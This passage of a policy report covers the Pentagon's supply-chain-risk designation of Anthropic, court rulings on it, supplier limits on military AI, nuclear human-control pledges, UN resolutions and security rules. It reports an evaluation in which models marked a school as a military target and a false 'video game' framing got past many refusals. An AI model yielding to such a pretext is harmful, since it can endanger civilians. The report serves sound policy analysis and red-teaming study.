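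After talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws, with opposite results (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August a federal court in California ruled one of them unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

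The Washington case was partly about possible manipulation by the supplier. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant to the risk.

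Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The California judge had found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The majority's concern is technically sound, since any company that trains a model can change how it behaves. But it applies to every outside supplier, so switching suppliers does not remove it. A disclosed restriction is also easier to plan around than a backdoor, although a refusal mid-operation could still lead to deaths.

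The case was unresolved in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are few to base a forecast on. The outcome may matter little to current operations. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

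### Suppliers' limits on military use

OpenAI, which supplies models to the Pentagon, has limits that sound similar. Its contracts bar using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, contract wording that OpenAI released in February applied the weapons limit only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If that wording still applies, the limit depends largely on Directive 3000.09 and could weaken when the Pentagon revises the directive.

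A supplier's written limits also do not determine what its model will do. On 8 October Anthropic announced rules against using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. In November the evaluation company Vals AI reported that leading models, including Anthropic's, readily marked military targets in battlefield images when asked, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Given satellite photographs of Minab, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards.

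Refusals were also easy to overcome. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 marked targets in 36 percent of responses to a plain request, but in 82 percent when the researchers claimed that the exercise was a video game. The test did not involve a military system or prompt injection, but it suggests that a model's refusals are a poor substitute for an authorisation gate, since one false sentence prevented many of them.

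### Nuclear pledges and what they cover

Even with a pledge that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, a false alarm like the one in 1979 could mislead them, so it matters whether the commitment also covers the warnings and advice they receive.

The broadest commitment by nuclear-armed states is in a joint paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They undertook to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year used similar language about the president's decisions, and Britain separately promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control. "Informing" should include warning and intelligence, but the joint paper does not define which actions are critical.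 Human involvement also does not rule out manipulation, since an officer who passes on a corrupted AI summary is involved in informing the decision.

President Biden and President Xi issued a narrower statement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such understanding between the two countries, and it included China, which had not joined the Western paper. The statement is political, has no means of verification, and does not mention early warning. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge.

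US law is more specific but still permissive. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping human judgment over nuclear use, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. The provision also states as national policy that AI should not compromise the validation of orders from command authorities. That wording is unusually relevant to manipulation, although a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition.

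The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would go further and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the Arms Control Association notes that the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Gillibrand had proposed in June.

| Commitment | Status | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Political pledge | Yes, through "informing", but without detail |
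| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political understanding | No |
| US act for 2025, section 1638 | Law stating national policy | Partly; it permits AI in early warning |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Not law | No; it covers launch and detonation |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Recommendation | Yes, as part of command and communications |

### United Nations votes

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are recommendations, so they create no legal duty, however large the majority. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, which would include decision-support software. It restates existing obligations and does not require a human to approve a strike.

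A year later the Assembly turned to AI in nuclear command, control and communications. In the committee vote in November 2025, 115 states supported a resolution calling for human control over such systems, 8 opposed it and 44 abstained. The full Assembly adopted the text in December. This UN action comes closest to addressing the danger of corrupted warnings, but the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, opposed it. No treaty in force specifically regulates autonomous weapons.

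### Rules on approval and rules on security

A rule can require human involvement, such as approval of a system's output, without protecting the system that informs the person, or do the reverse. The table shows the two requirements separately for some of the main Western rules that apply outside nuclear command.

| State or alliance | Human involvement | Security against manipulation |
|---|---|---|
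| United States | Judgment over the use of force, not approval of each strike (internal directive) | Cybersecurity and anti-tamper rules for weapons (internal directive); framework for AI and contractors (law) |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate" involvement in weapons (policy) | Management of AI-specific security risks in defence projects (internal directive) |
| NATO | Human judgment and the ability to switch systems off (political commitment) | Protection of allied AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage (political commitment) |
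| European Union | Oversight of high-risk civilian AI (law) | Resistance to poisoned data and altered inputs in high-risk civilian AI (law) |

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding law in the table, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes. Its duties for high-risk systems, once they apply, will cover AI used as a safety component in power and water supply, where the international guidance on industrial control systems is only voluntary.

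None of these rules requires a person to approve every strike. Ukraine's reported ban on AI making the final decision to attack comes closer.

The Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would combine the two kinds of rule for autonomous weapons and military AI. Operators would need ways to supervise and stop a system, and adequate data to monitor it. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, test systems against adaptive adversaries, and keep a central record of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and would still require only appropriate human judgment. Congress had not agreed on a final version by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.
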